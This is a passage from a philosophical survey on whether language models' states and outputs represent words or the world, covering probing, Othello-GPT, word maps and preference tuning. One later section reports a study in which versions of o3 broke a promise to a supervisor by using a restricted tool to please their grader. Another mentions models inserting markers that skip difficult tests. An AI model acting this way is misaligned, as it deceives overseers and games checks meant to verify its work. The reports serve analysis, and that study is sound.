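Two other accounts put less weight on what a speaker has in mind. Gareth Evans thought that people who know a name's bearer keep up a practice of using the name, and that others can join the practice by picking up the information in circulation. Everyone alive today is in the second group for the name "Aristotle", and a text-only model would be in that group for every name it uses. But Evans also required an intention to take part in the practice, so his account includes models only if we drop that requirement.

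Millikan's theory of language needs less adjustment. She holds that people keep copying words and sentence forms because these are useful to both speakers and hearers. A statement's function, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief, because of what earlier statements did and whatever the present speaker is thinking. If a model produces "water" because people's past uses of the word succeeded, its output belongs to the same line of copies. The ants' sentence doesn't, because the ants weren't copying anything. It remains unclear whether a model reproduces a word because of what the word did for people or only because it was frequent in certain contexts.

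### New names and missing intentions

A language model mostly writes new sentences, so it can't copy their meanings from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the view that models are like libraries, which pass on what people wrote and have no beliefs or intentions. They imagine a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word refers to whatever the original did, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words were arranged by chance. If a program instead takes this sentence from a book and changes the name to get "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model likewise preserves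 the intelligibility of its training text, and that this makes its new sentences meaningful.

New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet if the model did as it was told, nobody had ever used it for him. In another example, a model draws a picture with typed characters and names the parts. Those parts didn't exist before, so no earlier text could have referred to them.

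Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference, and find problems with each:

- People who rated the model's answers in post-training might supply it, but models without that training can probably do the task too.
- Its creators might, but two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced words that refer.
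- The user might, but a random process could have generated the prompt.
- Readers might, but a frog whose croak sounds like "rain", and which croaks only on nights before rain, would then be using an English word.

They suggest that the problem disappears if models have beliefs and intentions of their own. According to interpretationism, which Dennett and Davidson defended, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough, whatever is going on inside it.

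A tracking theorist could instead appeal to Millikan's theory, on which a signal can have content the first time it occurs, as a new honeybee dance does. If a model already had an inner state with the function of tracking Robespierre, and could attach any name to such a state, "Marion Starlight" could get its reference from that state. This would not require a full set of beliefs and desires, but it assumes that the model's inner states have functions that concern people and not just words.

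Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models' outputs have any reference to explain. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would say that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention fixes what "bat" means here, even though her hearers would take it to mean a cricket bat. They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string could belong to many possible languages and a speaker's attitudes settle which one she is speaking. Models lack such attitudes, they argue, so their outputs mean nothing. Users give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, and can still learn a lot that way.

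Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny models these attitudes partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about cricket or caves. This is true only at the first step. Later layers adjust the vector using the surrounding words, and Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on the language model BERT in which the vectors for different senses of a word fell into separate clusters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could correctly reply that telling two uses apart doesn't determine what either refers to.

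They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself. But a content externalist would expect the two models to match internally, as Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth do, and could still say that they represent different things. The example shows that one can't tell what a model represents from its parameters alone, which is compatible with the model representing something.

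Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, an inner state can have content in a system that has no communicative intentions, as the frog's detector does. Their account of unspoken beliefs is more relevant to inner states. On that account, a system has such beliefs about something if it contains units that correspond to its parts and vary systematically with them. They deny that language models contain such units for what words mean, but researchers can search a trained model for units that correspond to things in the world.

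## Whether predicting text can select for states that track the world

A unit that corresponds to Paris would probably also correspond to the way people use the word "Paris", so finding one would not settle what it represents. A tracking theorist has to ask why training kept the unit. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text, which suggests that the model's states can have no function except tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction can also give some states functions that concern the world. They make this claim only for limited domains and describe it as more controversial than their argument about post-training.

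### From predicting text to tracking its causes

The argument starts from the loss, the quantity that pre-training reduces. If xₜ is the token at position t in a text, the model gives it a probability based on the tokens before it, and the loss is

L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The actual next token adds 1 bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the model gave it 1/8. The formula is the same whether or not the text is true.

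A model could lower its loss by memorising sequences of tokens or by tracking whatever produces them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of it, so memorising is usually less efficient. For example, a table of the distances between 1,000 cities has 499,500 entries, but one can calculate them all from just 2,000 numbers, the cities' latitudes and longitudes. People can also state each distance in countless sentences, and a model with something like coordinates could predict many of these sentences without having stored any of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a proof that minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient way to compress the text. They add that when text comes from a structured domain, the best compression follows the domain's causal structure.

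The argument then runs as follows:

1. Pre-training favours parameters that lower the loss.
2. In some domains, tracking the causes of the text lowers the loss more cheaply than memorising the text.
3. So pre-training produces states that carry information about those causes, some of which are in the world.
4. Pre-training keeps these states because they carry information about the world.
5. So carrying that information is their function.

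The contested step is from 3 to 4. A state in a model might carry information about Paris only because it tracks text that does. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model's "proximate" function is to predict the next token, but it can also have "ultimate" functions, such as describing real situations, which it performs by predicting tokens.

The frog's detector also works indirectly, getting food into the frog by responding to small dark moving things. But the frog gets no food if it responds to the right pattern on its retina when there is no fly, whereas a model that predicts the right token lowers its loss even if the sentence is false. Facts about the world affect the loss only by affecting how well a state matches the text.

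Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that people's words can link a model to the world indirectly, but doubts that the model's functions are directed at particular things in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that selection shaped for feeding and fleeing, and loses that credibility when success is judged by linguistic adequacy. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together.

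### The evidence a tracking theory needs

To show that a state in a model represents something in the world, a tracking theorist needs evidence of three kinds:

- Someone can decode the worldly feature from the state. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict the feature from the model's activations, the numbers in its layers as it processes a text.
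- Changing the state changes the model's output in the way one would expect if the state had that content.
- The model's training history explains why it has the state by what the state tracks.

Without an intervention, a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has a state for what the probe reads. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) imagine a probe meant to read the position in a board game from a model's activations. The probe might instead recover the list of moves, which the model had as input, and work out the position from rules it learned in its own training. The model might then have no state for the position.

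Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a set of conditions that probes and interventions can test. A state R in a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables it to behave robustly in ways related to z, and R plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

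I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z).

H(R) is the uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains after learning z. The first condition requires only that the result be greater than zero, which is far less than the certainty Dretske demanded in 1981. Yetman argues that some states of language models meet all four conditions, but deliberately leaves open whether they represent features of text or of the world. Settling that question requires the last kind of evidence, about training history.

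### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer model to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are next to each other.

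After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02 per cent.

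They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained model. Probes with an extra layer of processing were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with 26.2 per cent for the untrained model.

Next, the researchers altered the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's original predictions. In another 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have made its predictions for these positions by matching a familiar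 sequence.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Othello-GPT instead encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its encoding of a black disc changes when the turn passes. Linear probes trained on these categories were highly accurate by the fourth layer. The encoding suits the model's task, since the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

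*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a bird that overhears a game of Othello and calls out moves that are nearly always legal. If you found two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matched the board, you would conclude that the bird was keeping track of the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found further evidence that they learn the board's layout. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, mention a finding that Othello-GPT derives its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. This affects how well the model reasons about the board, but those rules still require a state that tracks it.

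Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that tracking the board became the function of these states because it made them useful for predicting legal moves. This argument is convincing but limited in scope. A program generated the 20 million games, so no discs ever lay on a board. The moves so far also completely determine the position, whereas the sentences someone has read about Paris don't determine where Paris is. Othello-GPT is therefore like a model trained on strings of invented symbols. It shows that prediction can select for states that track something the tokens don't state directly, but here tracking the tokens well enough gives the same results as tracking the "world". Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call games a special class of domain, because games have explicit rules that define success exactly.

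### Maps and timelines

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave existing language models, including Meta's Llama-2, news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks. They then used linear probes to predict latitudes and longitudes, or dates, from the activations at the last token of each name or headline. For 39,585 places around the world, the probes on Llama-2 accounted for 88 to 91 per cent of the variation in location. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the results held when the researchers varied the prompt, and that some individual units tracked space or time. Gurnee and Tegmark said they had found "the basic ingredients of a world model".

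Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. Each vector is a compressed record of which other words a word tends to occur with, and it is the same in every sentence. Averages of the vectors for the words in a place's name accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in location. For 37,539 historical figures, similar averages accounted for 42 to 57 per cent of the variation in year of death.

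The language models did considerably better, but mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, no method ordered the items well, which a real map or timeline would do. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name. These matched Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on location and the smallest Llama-2 model on year of death.

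If a state represented a place's location whenever the location could be decoded from it, a list of word associations would represent the location too. The result doesn't show that language models track only word associations, and Barenholtz sets aside evidence from interventions.

It may seem odd that word associations contain a rough map at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how this happens. They start from the idea that how often two place names occur together depends on how far apart the places are. For words i and j,

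Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(dᵢⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur near each other, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word alone, and C depends only on the distance dᵢⱼ between them on the map. If C is 3 for neighbouring cities, their names occur together three times as often as they would by chance. The same holds for months and years, with time instead of distance.

Karkada and colleagues prove that learning from such statistics arranges word vectors in order. Months form a circle, years form a curved line, and a linear probe can recover the locations of places. Both simple word vectors and the activations of large language models match these predictions.

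The vectors for the months still formed a circle after every sentence in which two months occur together was removed, as long as the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. The time of year also affects many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, and together these words are enough to put the months in order.

A sceptic can use these findings to argue that statistics about words explain the map inside the model. A defender can answer that places and seasons explain those statistics, and that no particular pair of words is needed. The defender is right that the model's correlation with the world is no coincidence, so researchers are not merely reading a map into the numbers. But the findings explain how a state comes to carry information about where Paris is. The defender still has to show that pre-training kept the state because of Paris rather than because of the text.

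### Orbits without forces

The argument from pre-training also assumes that an efficient predictor will find the causes behind its data. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits without identifying the force that explains them. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between any two masses, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on orbits to test whether it would learn Newton's force law.

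The researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe, which gives a model a small amount of information about a new task and examines how it extrapolates. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to extrapolate in ways that fit Newtonian forces. Their model predicted the paths of planets very accurately, but it showed no such tendency. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of force, they got a nonsensical law. They also found that models that do better on this kind of probe do better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same underlying laws.

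*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the forces did not emerge, even in a GPT-2-sized model trained on 20 billion tokens. An earlier study by Vafa and others, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, likewise found that models could do well on existing tests while their internal models of games and city maps varied in coherence.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe more encouraging results from Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models' activations came to match the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, even when those probabilities formed an intricate fractal pattern. The ideal predictions in these experiments depend on estimating the hidden states, whereas one can predict an orbit from past positions without calculating a force.

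A model that predicts planets' positions may have states with the function of tracking those positions even if it fails to learn the forces involved, just as Kepler's beliefs were about planets although he didn't know Newton's law. But the failure does count against the general claim that models that predict efficiently track the causes of their data. A model may track whatever feature is useful for its predictions and miss the cause behind it. So the fact that Paris is among the causes of what people write doesn't show that a model tracks the city.

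### When a correspondence is good enough

The map in a language model suggests that content could be grounded in a match between whole patterns, rather than in the correlations between single states and single things discussed so far. In a structural correspondence, items inside a system are paired with items outside it so that relations among the inner items mirror relations among the outer ones. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is at certain places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together.

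Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural correspondence is never enough by itself to ground content, because such correspondences are far too common. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. A correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it, as a rat does if it uses the links between cells in its brain to find a short route to its goal.

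A system exploits a correspondence between its internal relations and external ones only if it meets two conditions. First, the system's later processing must depend on the internal relations. The neurons in a brain might differ slightly in colour in a way that matches something in the environment, but the brain doesn't exploit this match because nothing in it responds to the colour differences. Second, how well the system performs its task must depend on how closely the internal relations match the external ones.

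There is some evidence that language models meet the first requirement. Williams describes a study that found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" could make it produce "Beijing", and adding it for "Somalia" could make it produce "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

The second requirement is harder to meet, because a text-only model may have no task that concerns the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people have heard the news. "Warsaw" is then a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but correct if its task is to predict what people write. Following Shea, Williams holds that a model's training history determines its task. Pre-training strengthens the tendency to produce likely words even when those words are false,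 so a model with no further training has the task of predicting words.

A model trained to predict text might still use facts about the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's actual capital and adjust its answer, or it might rely directly on which country and city names tend to occur together. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would alter a layer of the model to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then alter it to match the pairs most common in text, and see which change improved the model's predictions more. The two sets of pairs probably differ, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

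Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They pushed a model's activations for a city away from the values that fit its real location, and the model's answers about which country the city was in became less accurate. Pushing the activations towards those values improved the answers only slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true rather than by how probable they were in text, and didn't test a rival pattern based on word use. So the experiment shows that the model uses its map, but not whether the model uses it as a map of places or as a guide to words.

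Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can provide the missing task. They cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick prompted GPT-3 with colour words paired with their red, green and blue values. Given examples only of reds, the model could predict suitable values for blues. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model may in effect learn such a task while processing the prompt, and that activity selected in this way could acquire functions concerning the world. This depends on a broad notion of selection. The prompt contains examples of correct answers, but nothing rewards the model's own answer or changes its parameters, so the activity does not occur because of any earlier success by the model.

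### A more favourable survey

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident than Williams. They take five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models satisfy all of them. A model's states must:

1. carry information about the world;
2. affect what the model does;
3. support reasoning of a kind that makes sense in everyday psychological terms;
4. mirror the structure of what they represent;
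5. result from some process of selection.

They rely largely on Othello-GPT for the first two conditions. For the third, they cite the study of space and time and an experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether something counts as a mop much as people do, by weighing its appearance, its use and its maker's intention. For the fourth, they cite evidence that the relations among a text-only model's states for colour words resemble the relations among colours in human perception.

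Their case for the fifth condition is that training keeps parameters that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that improve fitness. They see no reason why it should matter to a teleosemantic theory that mutations are random and changes in training are not. They are probably right, since learning isn't random either, and on most such theories it can still confer functions. But they also say that the function of a set of parameters depends on its role in reducing the loss. On that account, the function concerns text unless there is some further reason to think it concerns the world.

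One response to the charge that models are only "stochastic parrots", which repeat statistical patterns without understanding, is that predicting the words in a physics textbook is easier for a system with some grasp of physics. Training on prediction could therefore select for the ability to track physical facts. This inference is contested. A model can also predict what textbooks will say about forces by tracking what textbooks have said about them, and its predictions would be just as accurate if the textbooks were all wrong about physics.

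Considering the conditions one at a time also leaves a gap, because a theory that combines them requires a single state to meet them all for the same content. A state for a city may carry information about its location, a state in Othello-GPT may control the output, and a state for a colour word may fit into the right structure, but these are different states. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge negative findings, such as models that learn "A is B" but fail on "B is A", and say they want to clarify the debate rather than settle it. Their survey makes a good case that no condition excludes language models in principle.

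### Paris or "Paris"

The test for rival contents can make the disagreement more precise. A state that leads a purely pre-trained model to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" might represent that Paris is the capital of France, or that "Paris" is the word writers use at such points. If the state is inactive in texts about the Paris of Greek myth, we can easily rule out a crude version of the second content, on which the state represents the word "Paris" wherever it occurs. The serious rival is that the state represents the use of the word for the French capital. The table shows cases in which that use and the facts about the city differ.

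| What happens | If the state is about the city | If the state is about the use of the word | Predicting "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France moves its capital to Lyon, but writers haven't heard | Wrong | Correct | Succeeds |
| A hoax makes nearly everyone write that the capital is Lyon | Correct | Wrong | Fails |
| Paris takes a new name, which writers adopt | Correct | Wrong | Fails |
| France moves its capital to Lyon, and writers report it | Wrong | Wrong | Fails |

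In every case, the prediction succeeds exactly when the state is correct about how the word is used. Paris explains the state's survival only through its link with what people write. The frog's case is the reverse, because prey is what connects the pattern on its retina to the detector's survival. The distality problem therefore has a less welcome answer for the model, since the nearer candidate for the state's content, the use of the word, explains the success more directly.

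Shea's theory therefore favours the use of the word "Paris" over the city as what the state represents. Fodor's theory does too, because the state would stop responding to Paris if it stopped responding to text about Paris, but would still respond to the text if the city vanished. Tye's theory could favour the city if optimal conditions are those in which everything people write is true. But pre-training gives no reason to call those conditions optimal, since it works equally well on fiction.

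The best argument that such a state represents the city is that it might be useful across a wide variety of texts. A state used only to complete one stock phrase may well be about the phrase. But the same state might help a model predict train timetables, French novels, weather reports and political quarrels, in several languages. A full list of the word patterns it tracks would be enormous, and a list is a poor explanation of success, as Shea says about the list of fly species. The common factor is the city that the texts were written about. Millikan's theory may also allow this answer, since a full explanation of why the state kept working on new texts would mention the city they were about.

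This is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker than the argument that the frog's detector represents food, because the frog has to catch a fly and the model needs nothing from Paris. It would be stronger if researchers found a state that tracked the facts about a place and separate states that tracked what particular writers get wrong about it. Even then, Williams's experiment would have to show that the first state is useful because it matches the real place more closely, rather than because it matches common usage.

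## What feedback, sensors and action add

Pre-training rewards a model as much for predicting a common falsehood as for predicting a common truth. Developers usually go on to train the model on people's judgements of its answers. If those people mark down false answers, a state in the model might survive training because it tracks the facts. Some systems also learn from running programs or moving objects, where the outcome depends much less on anyone's judgement.

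### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard post-training as the clearest way for a language model's states to acquire content about the world. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Next, in preference tuning, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to favour responses like the chosen ones.

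The best-known method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how people would judge a response. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the reward model. If y⁺ is the response people chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected, DPO reduces

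L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

p₀(y) is the probability that the model gave response y before tuning, and p(y) is the probability that it gives y now. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With natural logarithms, L starts at about 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of y⁺ and halving that of y⁻ lowers L to about 0.22.

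Coelho Mollo and Millière's example uses DPO to improve factual accuracy. Judges compare pairs of responses solely by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to associate Australia with Sydney, and the judges prefer the response that names Canberra as the capital. Tuning makes "Canberra" more probable. A state that tracks which city is the capital is now more useful to the model than one that tracks which city people mention most. If tuning keeps such a state because it carries information about capitals, carrying that information becomes its function.

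The model doesn't have to be reliable. It can be wrong about the capital of Brazil, just as the frog's detector can be wrong about a pellet. But the argument covers only subjects on which the judges' preferences rewarded accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that other standards, such as helpfulness, depend on the world too. For example, instructions for mending a tap help only if following them stops the leak.

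Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no such change. They say a fine-tuned model still predicts the tokens most likely to follow a question in its dataset. This description fits instruction tuning fairly well but preference tuning less well, because people may prefer a response that would be improbable in any existing text. Still, the DPO formula has no term for truth. Truth affects training only through the judges' choice of y⁺, and the most serious objections start from that choice.

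### Whether fine-tuning is too marginal

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to determine whether a system's states are about anything. Pre-training makes language models impressive, and they already perform well without tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. A frog can't do much, but its detector still represents something. Tuning might improve a model only slightly and still introduce a standard of correctness that depends on the world.

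This answers the objection, but most of a model's states form during pre-training, so tuning would have to give new functions to existing states. Selection can do this. Penguins' ancestors already had wings when selection began to favour swimming with them. But only the states that helped with the judged answers would gain new functions, as with a chance duplicate that developers fine-tune briefly. A model's content could therefore be patchy, with one state about the capital of Australia and another, formed in much the same way, that concerns only how people write about Nero.

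Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2026 that models' abilities depend on fine-tuning much more than they did in 2023, when the two first circulated their argument.

### The truth or the raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model's states represent, but concludes that they come to represent human beliefs rather than the world those beliefs are about.

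Cojocariu argues that a language model, unlike a frog that goes hungry when its detector misfires, doesn't bear the consequences of its own misrepresentations. A rater compares the model's answer with what she believes, and the model receives her verdict as a single number. Her verdict reflects the world because she has dealt with it herself, but in Cojocariu's view the model only borrows her connection to it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access to truths only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort the truths.

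Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons, each between a true answer and a false one, and choose the true answer 950 times. A state that led the model to the true answer every time would earn 950 rewards, while one that led it to whichever answer the rater believed would earn all 1,000.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 50 mistakes are slips, which a model can't predict from the question, and how many are misconceptions that many people share, which a model can learn. If 30 are slips and 20 are shared misconceptions, the rewards are as follows.

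| What the state tracks | Rater is right (950) | Rater slips (30) | Rater shares a misconception (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 950 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Common opinion | 950 | 0 | 20 | 970 |
| What each rater believes | 950 | 30 | 20 | 1,000 |

Since no real state could anticipate the slips, the serious rival to truth is common opinion, which earns only 20 more rewards.

On Dretske's 1988 theory, a state can have something as its content only if it indicates that thing with probability 1 while learning recruits it. A state that always matched the raters' choices would have indicated their beliefs with probability 1, but it would have made the truth of an answer only 95 per cent probable. It could therefore acquire the function of indicating their beliefs but not the truth. A state that always matched the truth would have indicated the truth, and training could have recruited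 it for doing so, because matching the truth earned 950 rewards. The content therefore depends on which kind of state the model has. In practice, no state will perfectly match either the raters' choices or the truth while the model is learning, and on the strict theory its states then have no content of either kind.

Millikan's theory allows for imperfect correlations, but it ties content to whatever explained past successes. If success means getting the reward, the model succeeded because the rater believed its answer. Truth helped in 950 cases, but only because she believed it, and in the other 50 a true answer would have lost the model the reward. Shea's rough check supports the same conclusion. If a state now earns 900 rewards, making it match the truth perfectly would raise that to 950, while making it match common opinion perfectly would raise it to 970.

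Both results assume that the reward is the success that counts. Papineau's example of vervet monkeys suggests an alternative, because the content of an alarm call depends on what the monkeys that hear it do next. Users likewise act on a model's answers. Someone who asks when the last train leaves, and then goes to the station, benefits only if the answer is true, whatever a rater would have thought of it. If a company keeps and copies a model because such answers work out for its users, their truth partly explains the model's survival, independently of any rater's opinion. However, this selection is between whole models, and it gives a function to a particular state only if that state contributed to the answers that people valued.

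What developers want from raters may also matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one arrangement in which raters extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for. The developers can then overrule raters they think are wrong, which might remove some of the 50 mistakes but would leave any misconception they share with the raters. In another arrangement, raters provide evidence of what a community believes. If the developers want to know that, a state that tracks common opinion is performing its function.

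A state that represents people's beliefs still represents something outside the text, because what people believe is a fact about the world. So this challenge doesn't support the conclusion that language models represent only words. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent in matters that concern the world without having states directed at the world, at least when that competence is understanding.

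Cojocariu's complaint about borrowing proves less than it seems to. A sheepdog learns from a shepherd's praise, which sometimes rewards poor work, but it still perceives sheep rather than the shepherd's opinions. The dog can see the sheep for itself, though, while a text-only model has the difficulty of getting both its standard of success and its information from other people.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Going outside there is lethal, so the settlers soon use words like "outside" differently, but the model keeps recommending a walk in the fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states covary with text about a world and not with the world itself. But on a historical theory, a state can keep its function when its surroundings change. If the model's states were about open air before the journey, they still are, and its advice is simply bad. The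 example is more troubling on a theory like Buckner's, which ties content to a system's tendency to correct its errors, because this model can't correct itself until someone gives it new text.

### Models that side with the grader

Besides absorbing its graders' mistakes, a model might learn to aim at their approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using models whose grader is an automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers had to distinguish aiming at approval from aiming at the intended goal, because both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

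They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. In one test, a copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

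An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if its documents had described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24 per cent if they had described it as rewarding honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, the models also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader over users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

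Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour and drew no conclusion about theories of content, so treating their result as evidence about content is a further inference. The result suggests that training can make a real model more sensitive to what its grader rewards than to what its developers intended, and that the two can differ, as they do in the example of the raters. But it doesn't follow that states that seem to be about the world are really about the grader. A student who cares only about marks still has to learn where Canberra is, and a model that broke its promise still had to keep track of the tool it needed. The grader was also automated, so the study doesn't directly show whether models track the beliefs of human raters.

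### Success that no rater decides

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post about their paper, asked how a fine-tuned model differs from a simple controller such as an oven thermostat. Engineers tune both, and people judge whether they work, although human judgement plays a smaller part in some kinds of training.

Suppose a model writes programs to sort lists, and a computer runs each program on test lists. Whether a list comes out in order doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If training keeps a state in the model because the state tracks what a line of code will do, a tracking theorist can say the state represents what the code does.

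Passing the tests is still only a sign of success. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that a model may learn to add a marker that makes the computer skip difficult tests. If 980 of 1,000 programs pass because they work and 20 because they skip a test, "passes the tests" explains all 1,000 rewards, while "sorts the list" explains only 980. The same arithmetic applied to the raters, but whether a program passes is a fact about a computer rather than about anyone's opinion. Evolution is less open to this kind of error, because a frog can't live on pellets just because something has recorded them as flies.

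Tools also let a model's actions affect what it receives next. If it deletes a file and then lists the folder's contents, the list is shorter. A brain in a vat whose computer responds to its signals may develop states about the computer. A model that practises on a simulated office network may likewise develop states about files in the simulation. When developers connect it to a real network, the same states will respond to real files. Dretske's 1995 theory can explain this, because on that theory a state represents a property, such as a file's being missing, and the present connection determines which file it concerns.

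On a historical theory, a tool gives a model new functions only if training takes account of what the tool returns. A model not trained to use a search engine may still be able to look up the price of copper with one, and its states will then carry new information about copper. But it can use this information only through functions it already has.

### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a camera would connect a model to the world better than any amount of feedback on its writing. One of their examples is CLIP, a model from 2021 that learned to match pictures with captions. Given 100 pictures and their 100 captions, training makes CLIP's vectors more alike for the 100 right pairs and less alike for the 9,900 wrong ones. They doubt that this selects for states about dogs or trees, because CLIP succeeds whenever it makes the right match, and a link between certain pixels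 and the word "dog" might be enough for that.

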